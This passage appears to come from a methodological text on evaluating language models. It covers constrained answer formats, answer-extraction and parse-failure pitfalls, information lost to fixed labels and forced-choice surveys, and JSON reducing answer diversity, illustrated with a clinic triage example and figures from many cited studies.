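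A stronger version uses *two passes*. The clinic first asks the model for advice without mentioning labels. It then sends the advice back and asks for the matching label, with constrained decoding if it wants a guarantee. Lee and colleagues compared this with a single pass on the 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format. Two passes significantly improved accuracy in 42 of them and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Turning on thinking mode instead gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but lowered accuracy in 11 combinations. Two passes also partly repaired the damage to writing, while thinking mode did not. However, two passes roughly double the number of tokens and make the patient wait longer.

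Fan tried to get the same benefit from a single reply by telling the model to solve the problem in plain language and then restate the solution in JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% with the heavy schema to 82.0%, recovering about 80% of the loss. But this test also used much simpler JSON, and Haiku scored 86.0% in another test with a similarly short schema and no separate reasoning phase, so the shorter schema may explain the whole improvement. The result for GPT-4o-mini is more convincing, because it scored 56.7% when it reasoned first and 47.1% with the similarly short schema alone.

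Some programming interfaces make this separation difficult. With *function calling*, the model returns its answer as inputs for a program. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to use function calling on the hard maths problems, the model typically sent the inputs without any reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. It scored 59% when it could reason in one turn and call the function in the next.

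*Suffix-constrained generation*, the method that Hammal and colleagues propose, lets the model reason freely but forces the reply to end with a phrase such as "The answer is: B". They prove that a single decoding rule that allows any text followed by the required ending doesn't work. Because any text may come before the ending, the rule allows every token at every step. It can only stop the model from finishing without the phrase, and in early tests the model kept writing until it ran out of tokens.

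Their simplest solution is to let the model finish, delete its end signal, and then apply the mask while it writes a new ending. This raised OLMo 2's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.9% to 87.7% and left its multiple-choice scores almost unchanged. Some of the gain came from correct answers that the scoring rule had previously missed.

That solution fails if the model reaches its token limit before it finishes. A second algorithm keeps a spare ending ready. At each step, it compares the probability of the model's preferred next token with that of the most likely token that could begin the required ending. When the gap is small enough, it starts a new spare ending there. If the model reaches the limit, the algorithm uses the latest spare ending. In one example, the base version of OLMo 2 was partway through a problem about sweets when the algorithm ended the model's sentence with "The answer is: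 21", which was correct. Across GSM8K, the algorithm raised the base model's accuracy from 60.8% to as much as 69.9%.

The timing of the switch affects accuracy. When the algorithm used the ending with the smallest gap instead of the latest one, the instruction-tuned model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.9% to between 24% and 38%, depending on the measure of the gap. This version tended to cut the working short and give an intermediate result as the answer.

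Nguyen and colleagues' program leaves the output unmasked until the model produces a *trigger token*, such as an opening brace or the end signal, and then enforces the schema. In a puzzle about dancers who swap partners, the model reached "Helga" in its unmasked reasoning, and the enforced part gave the matching letter, A. The method adds only 10 to 20 tokens to a reply. The clinic would need a trigger that the model won't use in its reasoning, or the masking would start too early.

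They compared this method with a two-pass approach in which a second model extracted the answer. Llama-3-8B was more accurate with this method than with two passes on Shuffled Objects (39.0% versus 27.0%) and on judging whether sentences about sports were plausible (77.4% versus 69.5%), but slightly less accurate on Last Letter. Some of the gains probably reflect mistakes by the second model, which in some tasks failed to find answers that were there.

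The second step can also pick the most probable label, as many multiple-choice tests do, given a prompt that includes the free answer. Scoring every label is practical for the clinic's three but takes a lot of computation for a list of thousands, such as the names of bird species. With masking, the model only has to generate one label.

None of these methods can settle an answer that the model left open. The free reply might tell the patient to go in now if the pain lasts more than ten minutes and otherwise to ring the doctor, but the second step still has to choose between URGENT and ROUTINE. The clinic can reduce the problem by asking the model to end its free reply with one main recommendation.

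## Reading off the answer

Suppose the clinic lets the model reason freely and asks it to end with "Final answer:" and one of the three labels. To score each reply, a program finds this marker, extracts the answer that follows, normalises it (removes differences that shouldn't count, such as capitalisation), and compares it with the answer key.

### What can go wrong at each step

In each row of this table, the model gives the correct label, URGENT, but a flaw in the program makes the reply score zero.

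| Step | End of the reply | Flaw in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Find the marker | "My recommendation: URGENT" | It looks only for "Final answer:" |
| Extract | "Final answer: URGENT, not ROUTINE" | It takes the last label it finds |
| Normalise | "Final answer: \*\*Urgent\*\*" | It leaves the asterisks in place |
| Compare | "Final answer: URGENT (call 999)" | It requires the whole line to equal "URGENT" |

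Only the first of these replies is a parse failure. The program can also err in the model's favour. Like a keyword rule, it may miss a negation and count "Final answer: not URGENT" as correct.

Sometimes the marker is missing because the model ran out of tokens. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different limits on reply length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 51.55% with 256, where 59.2% of replies still hit the limit. With 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%. An evaluator who sees many parse failures should therefore check how many replies hit the limit before rewriting the extractor.

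In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose to parse failures and how much to later errors. They told 36 open-weight models to finish with "Final answer: [answer]" on 15 tests, then compared the scores from ordinary extraction rules with the verdicts of a model judge that agreed with human labels 97.5% of the time. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3 70B scored 73.1 points lower under the rules than under the judge, and parse failures accounted for 71.5 of those points. On MMLU, Qwen-3 32B lost 27.9 points and fell 19 places in the ranking, although the rules could parse almost all of its replies. A low rate of parse failures therefore doesn't show that a program reads the answers correctly.

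### One set of replies, three scores

Verma also tested how far the extractor alone can move a score. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, and Verma scored the saved replies with three different rules:

- The last-number rule took the last number anywhere in the reply. It found 1,192 correct answers, or 90.37%.
- The strict rule took only a number directly after "####", the marker that GSM8K uses. It found 1,159, or 87.87%.
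- The loose rule looked for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, and otherwise took the last number. It found 720, or 54.59%.

The strict rule missed replies in which the final value wasn't at the marker, for example because the model kept writing after it. The loose rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. These invented replies to a problem whose answer is 18 show how each rule can fail. A slash marks a line break.

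| Reply | Last number | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16 − 7 = 9 / She sells them at 2 dollars each and makes 18 dollars. / #### 18" | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| "She makes 18 dollars." | 18 | none | 18 |
| "#### 18 / She could do this 5 days a week." | 5 | 18 | 5 |

Verma doesn't recommend the last-number rule for general use, and the rule's failure on Hammal and colleagues' hash-brown problem is a good reason not to. A rule's name also isn't enough to identify it. In the experiment on token limits, the same model scored 92.04% "strict accuracy" on the same questions with the same 512-token limit. Something else must have differed between the two runs, and a reader can't tell what it was from the word "strict".

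### Reading probabilities instead of text

An evaluator who compares the probabilities of the answer letters doesn't need an extractor, but must read those probabilities at the right position in the text. Verma scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three used either a chat template (the markup that chat models expect around each turn of a conversation) or a plain prompt, whichever suited the scoring method. The fourth used a chat template with a method that doesn't suit it.

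| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model writes an answer; chat template, no worked examples | 77.20% |
| Model writes an answer; chat template, five worked examples | 75.20% |
| Program compares the choices' probabilities; plain prompt, five worked examples | 75.80% |
| Program compares the letters' probabilities at the start of the reply; chat template | 21.10% |

Guessing among four options would score about 25%. The last method assumes that the model starts its reply with a letter, which it didn't reliably do with the chat template. The 21.10% score therefore reflects a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring method, but an evaluator who saw only this score would conclude that the model lacked the knowledge being tested.

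This mistake has no standard correction. When Verma repeated the comparison between written answers and letter probabilities, the gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Verma didn't isolate the reason for the difference.

Researchers had found the same weakness in earlier chat models. A model that would write "Sure! The answer is A" may still give B a higher first-token probability than A, much as masking out "It" changed the label in the previous section. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the first-token choice with the written answer for six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On questions from opinion surveys, the two differed up to 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model. The causes included polite openings and refusals.

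On MMLU, the same model's first-token choice differed from its written answer on 51.4% of questions, and its accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. The two readings can disagree even when their accuracies are similar. One Mistral model scored 51.2% and 52.0%, but its readings differed on 15.1% of questions. Such disagreement matters more in an opinion survey, which has no accuracy to report because the choices themselves are the result.

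Worked examples can distort the first-token reading too. When the prompt included a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, but its written answers were spread more evenly.

### Comparing extractors with human readers

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested which method comes closest to a human reader. They gave eight small models multiple-choice questions with four kinds of prompt: one just asked the question, one asked for reasoning first, one required the exact form "Answer: [label]", and one included worked examples. Four annotators then read 1,000 replies to questions from a corrected version of MMLU, 250 for each prompt, and recorded the answer they understood each reply to give.

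The table gives each method's agreement with the annotators, and the annotators' agreement with one another, as Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The pattern rules are 18 search patterns, such as "correct answer is" followed by a letter. xFinder-Llama is a language model trained to extract answers.

| Method | Question only | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Worked examples |
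|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Pattern rules | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Llama | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another annotator | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All the methods worked well with a fixed format. When the model reasoned first, people could still read the answers, but the programs did much worse. The pattern rules found no answer in 8.2% of those replies, compared with 0.6% of the fixed-format replies.

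This changed the conclusion about whether reasoning helps. When pattern rules extracted the answers, the models averaged 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format, so reasoning seemed to make no difference. With xFinder, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%. An evaluator measuring how much a fixed format lowers scores, as in the previous section, could therefore miss a real drop because the extractor misses more of the free answers than the fixed-format ones.

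The annotators found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 replies, and 29 of those came from the prompt that asked for reasoning.

| Problem | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The reasoning supports Europe, but the reply ends "Answer: B. Africa" | 23 |
| Token limit | The reply stops before reaching an answer | 15 |
| No listed option | "none of the given choices match this answer" | 12 |
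| Refusal | "I couldn't find any information" | 6 |
| Wrong letter | "The capital of France is A. Paris", when Paris is option C | 2 |

xFinder rarely recognises contradictions. The researchers made 1,000 test replies by changing the final answer so that it no longer fitted the reasoning, and xFinder-Llama marked only 1.9% of them as invalid. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. The clinic's software will act on the final label even if the reasoning supports another one, so for the clinic the label is the answer. An evaluator studying medical knowledge may prefer to set such replies aside.

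A more serious problem is that xFinder sometimes answers the question itself. In one test, the replies stated that one of the options was correct without identifying it. xFinder-Llama still chose a letter for 58.9% of them, and 68.2% of those letters were right. Such an extractor can mark a model correct when its reply doesn't contain an answer.

### Numbers in other languages

Normalisation rules written for English can make a model look worse in other languages. MGSM is a set of 250 GSM8K problems that translators put into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) first scored answers to these problems with a widely used program that deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point. In French, where a full stop can separate thousands, the program reads "2.000" as 2. It also reads "18,00" (eighteen) as 1800.

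GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. With a better extractor and the same questions, its French score rose to 90.0%. The researchers also corrected mistakes in the questions, many of them translation errors, which raised the French score to 98.4%, 1.2 points below the corresponding English score. Gemma 3 27B often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali numerals, which didn't match the ordinary digits in the answer key. Changing only the extractor raised its score from 45.2% to 86.4%.

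The improved extractor takes the last number in the reply and drops two zeros after a comma or full stop, treating them as the cents in a price. This works because every answer in MGSM is a whole number. The researchers warn against using the rule unchanged on other tests. On a test with decimal answers, "1.500" could mean one and a half or fifteen hundred, and the program would have to identify which convention the model was following.

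### How to count a parse failure

Even a good extractor will leave some replies without a label. An evaluator can count such a reply as a wrong answer, a missing answer, or a fault in the test.

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts a refusal or an unreadable response as wrong, on the grounds that an exam measures correct answers and the model hasn't given one. Every model's score therefore covers the same questions, so no model gains by failing to answer the hard ones. But the rule can penalise sensible behaviour. When the researchers removed the images from some questions, models in the GPT-5 family sometimes replied that the figure was missing, and the benchmark scored those replies as incorrect.

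The argument for treating an unreadable reply as a missing answer is that it doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which tests models on sorting documents into sixteen categories, counts unreadable replies as errors but acknowledges that this mixes accuracy with instruction-following. Mistral 7B gave 2,771 unreadable replies in 38,377 documents, and gpt-oss-20b gave 9. Excluding these replies raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points but didn't reverse any of the study's comparisons between prompts.

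Leaving out unreadable replies is risky when the failures aren't random. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) disturbed models' internal computation and tested whether the models could report it. Parse failures became more common as the disturbance grew, so dropping them excluded a larger share of the strongly disturbed cases. Dropping replies can also leave a score that covers only a small part of the test. In *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026), only 17% of one model's replies to one task were readable. The model averaged 27.38 on those replies and 4.64 on the whole task.

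For the clinic, dropping replies could hide missed emergencies. Suppose 50 messages are truly urgent, and the model labels 40 URGENT and 5 ROUTINE, while its other 5 replies can't be parsed. Its *recall*, the share of emergencies it catches, is 80% if all 50 messages are counted but 89% if only the 45 with a label are. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), in which models check whether formal mathematics matches its intended meaning, uses both conventions, leaving failures out of recall but including them in accuracy.

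The third view is that the evaluator is at fault if a person could read the answer and the program couldn't. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) supports this view. Its original parser failed on 19.5% of replies when the prompt had no worked examples and on 76% when it had five, because the examples changed how the models wrote. That parser would have ranked Llama 3.3 70B last, although it was the strongest model when the prompt had no examples. A better parser cut the failure rate to about 2% for prompts with many examples.

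Researchers can repair a faulty parser and score the saved replies again. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural norms, did this with more permissive patterns, then resent the prompt to three models that still had many parsing failures. None of the new replies could be parsed either. The benchmark labels the remaining unparsed replies UNKNOWN and keeps them in the total, but doesn't count them as any type of error.

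How to count an unreadable reply depends on what the score is for. If the clinic is testing the exact prompt and software that it will use with patients, a reply without a readable label is a failure, even if the model can triage correctly. If the clinic wants to know whether the model can triage correctly, it should fix the extractor first and then report the replies that are still unreadable separately. In an attitude survey no answer is wrong, so an unreadable reply can only be counted as missing.

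Before seeing the results, the evaluator should decide how to count replies that can't be parsed. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that 168 of 10,560 replies from a Llama model couldn't be parsed, and that the study's original plan hadn't specified how to count them.

### The range of possible scores

Whatever the policy, the evaluator can work out how much the unread replies could matter. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, the program can parse 900 of them, and 720 are right. The score is 720/900 = 80% of the parsed replies and 720/1,000 = 72% of all replies. If all 100 unparsed replies were also right, it would be 820/1,000 = 82%. In general, with *n* replies, of which *p* parse and *r* are right,

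*r*/*n* ≤ true score ≤ (*r* + *n* − *p*)/*n*.

The limits differ by the parse-failure rate, here 10 points. They are reliable only if the program read the parsed replies correctly, which it didn't for Qwen-3 32B on MMLU.

Suppose a second model has 990 parsed replies and 770 right answers. It scores 77.8% of parsed replies and 77% of all replies, and its upper limit is 78%. The first model scores higher on parsed replies but lower on all replies. Since the second model's range lies inside the first model's, we can't tell from these data which is better.

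Reading some of the unparsed replies would narrow the range. If the clinic's doctors read a random 50 of the first model's 100 and find that 30 are right, they can estimate that about 60 of the 100 are right. That puts the model's score at about 78%, give or take a point.

### What to report with the score

To interpret a score that depends on extraction, a reader needs to know:

- the exact extraction rule, preferably as code, including what it does with several candidate answers;
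- the normalisation rules for capitals, punctuation, units and number formats;
- whether the program read written text or probabilities, and at which position in the reply;
- the prompt, including the order of any worked examples, since reordering the same five examples moved Qwen3-8B's MMLU score between 35.8% and 69.8% in Verma's test;
- the token limit and the share of replies that reached it;
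- the parse-failure rate for each model and prompt, and how the score counts those failures;
- how often the extractor agreed with people who read a sample of the replies.

A sample checked by hand should include replies that the program marked correct. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, extracted a valid answer from 99.9% of about 102,000 replies, so leaving out the rest hardly affected the results. They also checked 1,280 items by hand and agreed with the program on 98.7%. However, on every test except one, they checked only replies that the program had marked wrong or unreadable. Such a check can find right answers that the program missed, but not wrong answers that it accepted.

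## What a fixed set of answers leaves out

Even when a program reads every label correctly, a label contains much less information than the reply it came from. The number of permitted answers alone determines the maximum information a label can contain.

### The limit in bits

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One choice among *K* answers carries at most log₂ *K* bits. That is 1 bit for "agree" or "disagree", 1.58 bits for the clinic's three labels and 2.32 bits for a five-point scale. A choice reaches this limit only if the model gives all the answers equally often. Otherwise the average is

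*H* = −(sum of *p* log₂ *p* over all the answers),

where *p* is the share of replies that give each answer. If a model labels 60% of messages ROUTINE, 30% SELF-CARE and 10% URGENT, each label carries 1.30 bits on average.

Suppose a mother writes that her toddler has had a temperature of 39°C since this morning and asks whether that is too high for him to stay at home. A free-form reply could contain all of the following.

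| Kind of content | Example from the reply |
|---|---|
| Reason | "He is still drinking and playing, which is a good sign." |
| Condition | "Ring us today if he stops drinking or gets a rash." |
| Doubt | "I can't tell from your message how he is breathing." |
| Objection to the question | "How he behaves matters more than the exact temperature." |

The label SELF-CARE includes none of this. The clinic could add a yes-or-no field for each kind of content, which would give 3 × 2⁴ = 48 possible answers and raise the limit to 5.58 bits. But the mother still wouldn't learn which signs to watch for if she saw a "yes" for "condition".

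Because a fixed answer leaves out the model's reasons, a good model and a bad one can get the same score. For example, one model tells the man who has had chest pain on and off since lunch that this could be his heart and that he should call 999 if the pain gets worse. Another tells him that he has pulled a muscle, but should come in today because the physiotherapist is away tomorrow. If both models choose URGENT, both get full marks. Testing more messages will separate them only if the second model's poor reasoning leads to a wrong label on another message.

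Evaluators can also infer more from a choice than it supports. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses everyday dilemmas, one of which asks whether Emma should disclose her health status. The dataset links disclosure to six values, including honesty, courage and love, and links silence to self, independence and privacy. A model that chooses disclosure is counted as preferring each of the six values to each of the other three. This one binary choice yields 18 pairwise preferences, although the model may have chosen disclosure for honesty alone.

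### One average from different answers

Averaging ratings discards even more information. Suppose the clinic asks two models 20 times each to rate the statement "Doctors should always tell a patient's family about a serious diagnosis" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first model answers 3 every time. The second answers 1 ten times and 5 ten times. Both average 3, the neutral rating, although the second model never gives it. The standard deviation is 0 for the first model and 2 for the second, so reporting it with the average would distinguish them.

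The same thing can happen across questions. A model that strongly supports half of a set of policies and strongly opposes the other half also averages 3, and its answers may be sensible. *GYROval* warns that an average can make such a model look moderate, and acknowledges that its own scores have this limitation. An earlier study by the same team found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, made individualist choices in some scenarios and collectivist ones in others.

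An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing the whole distribution of answers, but this doesn't help if the list of permitted answers changed how the model responded.

### Making models take a side

The best-known evidence on what a fixed set of answers leaves out comes from Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of these four options.

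Röttger and colleagues first tested ten models without any such instruction. Four gave no valid choice on any statement, and even the most compliant, a small Mistral model, gave one on only 75.8%. Of the 100 invalid replies that the researchers read, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, but 63 still gave arguments for both sides and 22 for one side. Only 6 were refusals to answer. Most of these replies therefore contained arguments that the four options couldn't record.

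The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. The two versions of GPT-3.5 gave valid choices at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 gave few or none. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but not those that warned of terrible consequences. The choice of instruction therefore partly determined which models an evaluator could place on the political compass.

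In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model wrote about each of the 62 statements in formats such as a blog post or an opinion piece, and GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the statements when it chose from the list but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. The Mistral model did the same on 23 statements. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

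The free-text prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so this result doesn't show what they would have written without that instruction. The task changed from picking an option to writing a text for some audience. The researchers report that the written answers were generally more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions. But since every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, a simpler explanation is that the models tended to agree with statements in a questionnaire, or to disagree with them in an essay. Either tendency could look like a political shift, depending on which statements it affected.

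Free-text answers weren't a stable standard either. Across ten wordings of the prompt, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 statements when choosing from the list and on 13 when answering in free text. The figures for Mistral were 14 and 10.

Newer models seem more willing to choose an answer. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) gave the same test to models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya families with the instruction "Only give one choice". In English, only 0.3–1.8% of the answers were unusable, though the rate was high in Persian. Fewer refusals make the test easier to run, but they also leave the evaluator with less evidence that a model would not normally take a side.

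Some recent models still avoid taking sides when they write. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues in the 2026 Swedish election. On 77 of those issues, at least half of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent. A test that allowed only "agree" or "disagree" would have recorded a position on all 77. One compromise is to let the model write and include a neutral category in the scoring. *POW* (2025) did this by having 27 models write essays on the Political Compass statements and another model rate the essays on a five-point scale.

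### Ratings against open answers

A scale with a neutral point removes one obvious flaw of the Political Compass Test, but the format can still affect the answers. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by detaining suspects without charge after threats to infrastructure. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 either rated the government's action from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) or responded in a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale.

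The researchers compared the two formats by measuring the gap between their score distributions, because different distributions can have the same mean. The gap varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings and paragraphs matched poorly in every language, while those of two Qwen models matched well.

They also compared the models with four graduate students, who rated 20 of the English scenarios. No model differed significantly from the students when it gave ratings, but nine of the eleven did when they wrote paragraphs. The table shows the average difference from the students for four of the models, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

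| Model | Ratings | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.85* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.14 | −0.60* |
| Mistral Medium 3 | +0.39 | +0.28* |
| GPT-4o | +0.34 | +0.18 |

The contrast between no significant differences in the ratings and nine in the open answers exaggerates the effect of the format. Mistral Medium differed less from the students in its open answers than in its ratings, but only the difference in open answers was significant. The comparison of ratings was evidently less precise, so its lack of significant differences isn't evidence of agreement. The students are also a weak benchmark, because their individual averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60 and any two of them gave the same rating only 21% of the time.

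The results for Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4 are harder to dismiss. When the models wrote a paragraph instead of giving ratings, Llama's average on the five-point scale rose by about 0.6 points and Claude's fell by about 0.7. The two models were almost the same when measured by ratings, but nearly one and a half points apart in their open answers.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also finds that models' value priorities change with the way the evaluator asks. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models first rated 40 general descriptions of what a person might care about, then gave open answers to specific conflicts, such as whether a country should build a dam that would secure its power supply but damage the environment downstream. In the open answers, tradition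 and benevolence (care for people close to you) became more important relative to other values in all ten models, while conformity and power became less important in nine.

The researchers then required the models to make an immediate, binding choice between the two sides, with no compromise allowed. Security rose in all ten models, while tradition, which had risen in the open answers, fell in nine.

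These shifts can't be attributed to the answer format alone. The ratings were of general statements, while the open answers dealt with specific cases. The binding choice came with high stakes and a warning that delay would cause "systemic failure", which could easily make a model favour security. The experiment does show that a questionnaire ranking of values poorly predicts what the same model will prioritise in a specific conflict.

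In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) changed the permitted answers more directly. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, using 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. They then compared the resulting ranking with the values the models favoured in concrete dilemmas. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

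When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. The researchers dropped these neutral answers and ranked the values using only the definite ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between its value ranking and its forced choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forcing an answer seems to have mixed the model's firmer preferences with choices it made only because it had no neutral option.

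But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Those models gave neutral answers so often that too few definite choices remained for a reliable ranking. An evaluator could therefore call the same model consistent or inconsistent, depending on where neutral answers were allowed.

### Evidence that the formats agree

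Other studies find that closed and open answers often agree. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, political questions in two formats, five-point multiple choice and free text. For the seven open-weight models, scores from the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases.

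Some of the apparent disagreement between the formats must come from the difficulty of scoring free text. Three model judges scored it, and any two of them put the same text in the same category (for, against or neutral) only 70–78% of the time. Multiple-choice answers varied less than free-text answers when the researchers repeated a question.

The results suggest that neither multiple-choice nor free-text answers are generally more robust to slanted questions. When the researchers replaced a term such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", the open-weight models switched sides in 24.0% of the multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8% of the free-text pairs. Questions with a loaded premise, however, moved the free-text answers more in eight of the ten models. The researchers had predicted larger effects in free text throughout.

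Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, had GPT-5.4 play 50 fictional characters in 500 social situations. In each one, the character had to choose whether to fake an emotion, work to change the feeling itself, or express it openly. The researchers correlated personality traits with how often the characters chose each response. To check whether the forced choice had created their main result, they repeated the experiment with a rating from 1 to 5 for each response.

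Every correlation that was significant under forced choice kept its direction with ratings. For example, the correlation between conscientiousness and working to change the feeling was 0.60 with forced choice and 0.63 with ratings. Some weak, non-significant correlations changed sign, but the results are good evidence that the main pattern didn't depend on having to pick one option. Ratings are also a closed format, though, so the check can't show whether the characters would have behaved the same way in free text.

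Researchers disagree about which way forced choice shifts answers. *GYROval* treats two findings as opposites. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers became close to random after corrections for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural effects became stronger without a closed list of answers. As *GYROval* describes them, though, both findings could mean that closed answers hide differences between models.

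Two other studies in the same review conflict more clearly. Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent across multiple-choice and open-ended questions. STONIC, another test of values, compared each model's questionnaire answers with its free-text responses to situations and found a median rank correlation of only 0.04. The studies used different questions and models, so the effect of answer format may well depend on both.

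Closed answers also make models easy to compare. *GYROval* uses forced choices between two options, and its ranking of models stayed broadly stable across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, even where scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed choices don't capture the richness of open-ended reasoning, but defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large comparisons. This is a reasonable defence of comparing models within one format, but it doesn't justify assuming that they would rank the same way in their free answers.

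### How asking for JSON makes answers more alike

A required format can change a model's answer even when it doesn't rule out any answers. In July 2026, Tapan Parikh tested this on 44 models, using questions with many equally good answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* reports the results for 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word". The ordinary version of each prompt ended with "Reply with one word only". The JSON version asked for the word in a field called "word" but didn't enforce the format. Each model answered each version four times.

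Parikh measured how unusual each answer was by its *surprisal*. Leaving aside a small correction for answers that no other model gave, this is

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that are the same).

If half of the other models' answers are "oak", then "oak" has a surprisal of 1 bit. An answer that makes up one in eight has 3 bits. Asking for JSON lowered the average from 1.80 bits to 1.58, which is like going from an answer that 29% of the other replies share to one that 33% share. (The second figure matches the limit for three labels only by coincidence.)

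The effect was much larger on "Pick a word". The most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% of replies to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so JSON mostly increased the share of answers that were already common.

The average doesn't show how much the models differed. Only six of the 44 changed significantly when considered individually, all towards the common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed most, from 2.63 bits to 1.32. Some models also began to favour new answers. In a repeat with 20 samples, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary chat, but named it every time in JSON. An evaluator who used only one format would see a consistent result and have no reason to suspect that the other format gave a different one.

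The type of format mattered too. The next table includes only models that followed each format at least 90% of the time.

| Requested format | Change in average surprisal | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | −0.22 bits | yes |
| XML | −0.23 bits | yes |
| YAML | −0.09 bits | no |
| CSV | −0.09 bits | no |
| Word in square brackets | +0.13 bits | yes |

Square brackets instead made the answers more varied, so not every required wrapper makes models more conventional. Parikh suggests that the conventional answers come mainly from training models to use software tools, which usually exchange data in JSON or XML. The brackets may have looked more like a fill-in-the-blank game, but that is a guess. Each format was also requested with only one wording, so a different request for JSON or brackets might have had a different effect.

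Enforcing the JSON format lowered the average by only another 0.03 bits on the 36 models that supported enforcement. Most of the effect came from requesting the format, as it did for accuracy in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

Surprisal compares each model with the others, so a model's score can change even if its answers don't. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose by 0.56 bits when the models answered in JSON, mainly because the other models moved towards the common answers while it mostly kept its own. The ordinary prompts also asked for a single word, so the experiment measures the effect of JSON on answers that were already very short. It doesn't measure how much variety is lost when a model answers with a word instead of a paragraph.

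### When the loss matters

The missing detail is harmless if the people using the result would treat all replies with the same label the same way. This is usually true of factual questions with one right answer. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can name the capital of Australia only needs to check whether it answers "Canberra". It also doesn't matter if every model gives the same answer. But the options must include the right answer, and the format must not make the model less accurate.

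The clinic's sorting software meets the same criterion, because it puts each message in one of three queues and the model's reasons don't change which queue is right. Parikh likewise sees no harm in reduced variety when software extracts a fact or sorts items into categories. But if the clinic sends the model's reply to the patient, the label is no longer enough. The toddler's mother needs to know to ring if he stops drinking, and a test that scores only the label SELF-CARE can't show whether the model would have told her.

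Users who ask a model to brainstorm or simulate a survey want variety as part of the result. A company that asks a model to play 1,000 customers and reply in JSON could mistake the model's most frequent answer for a popular opinion.

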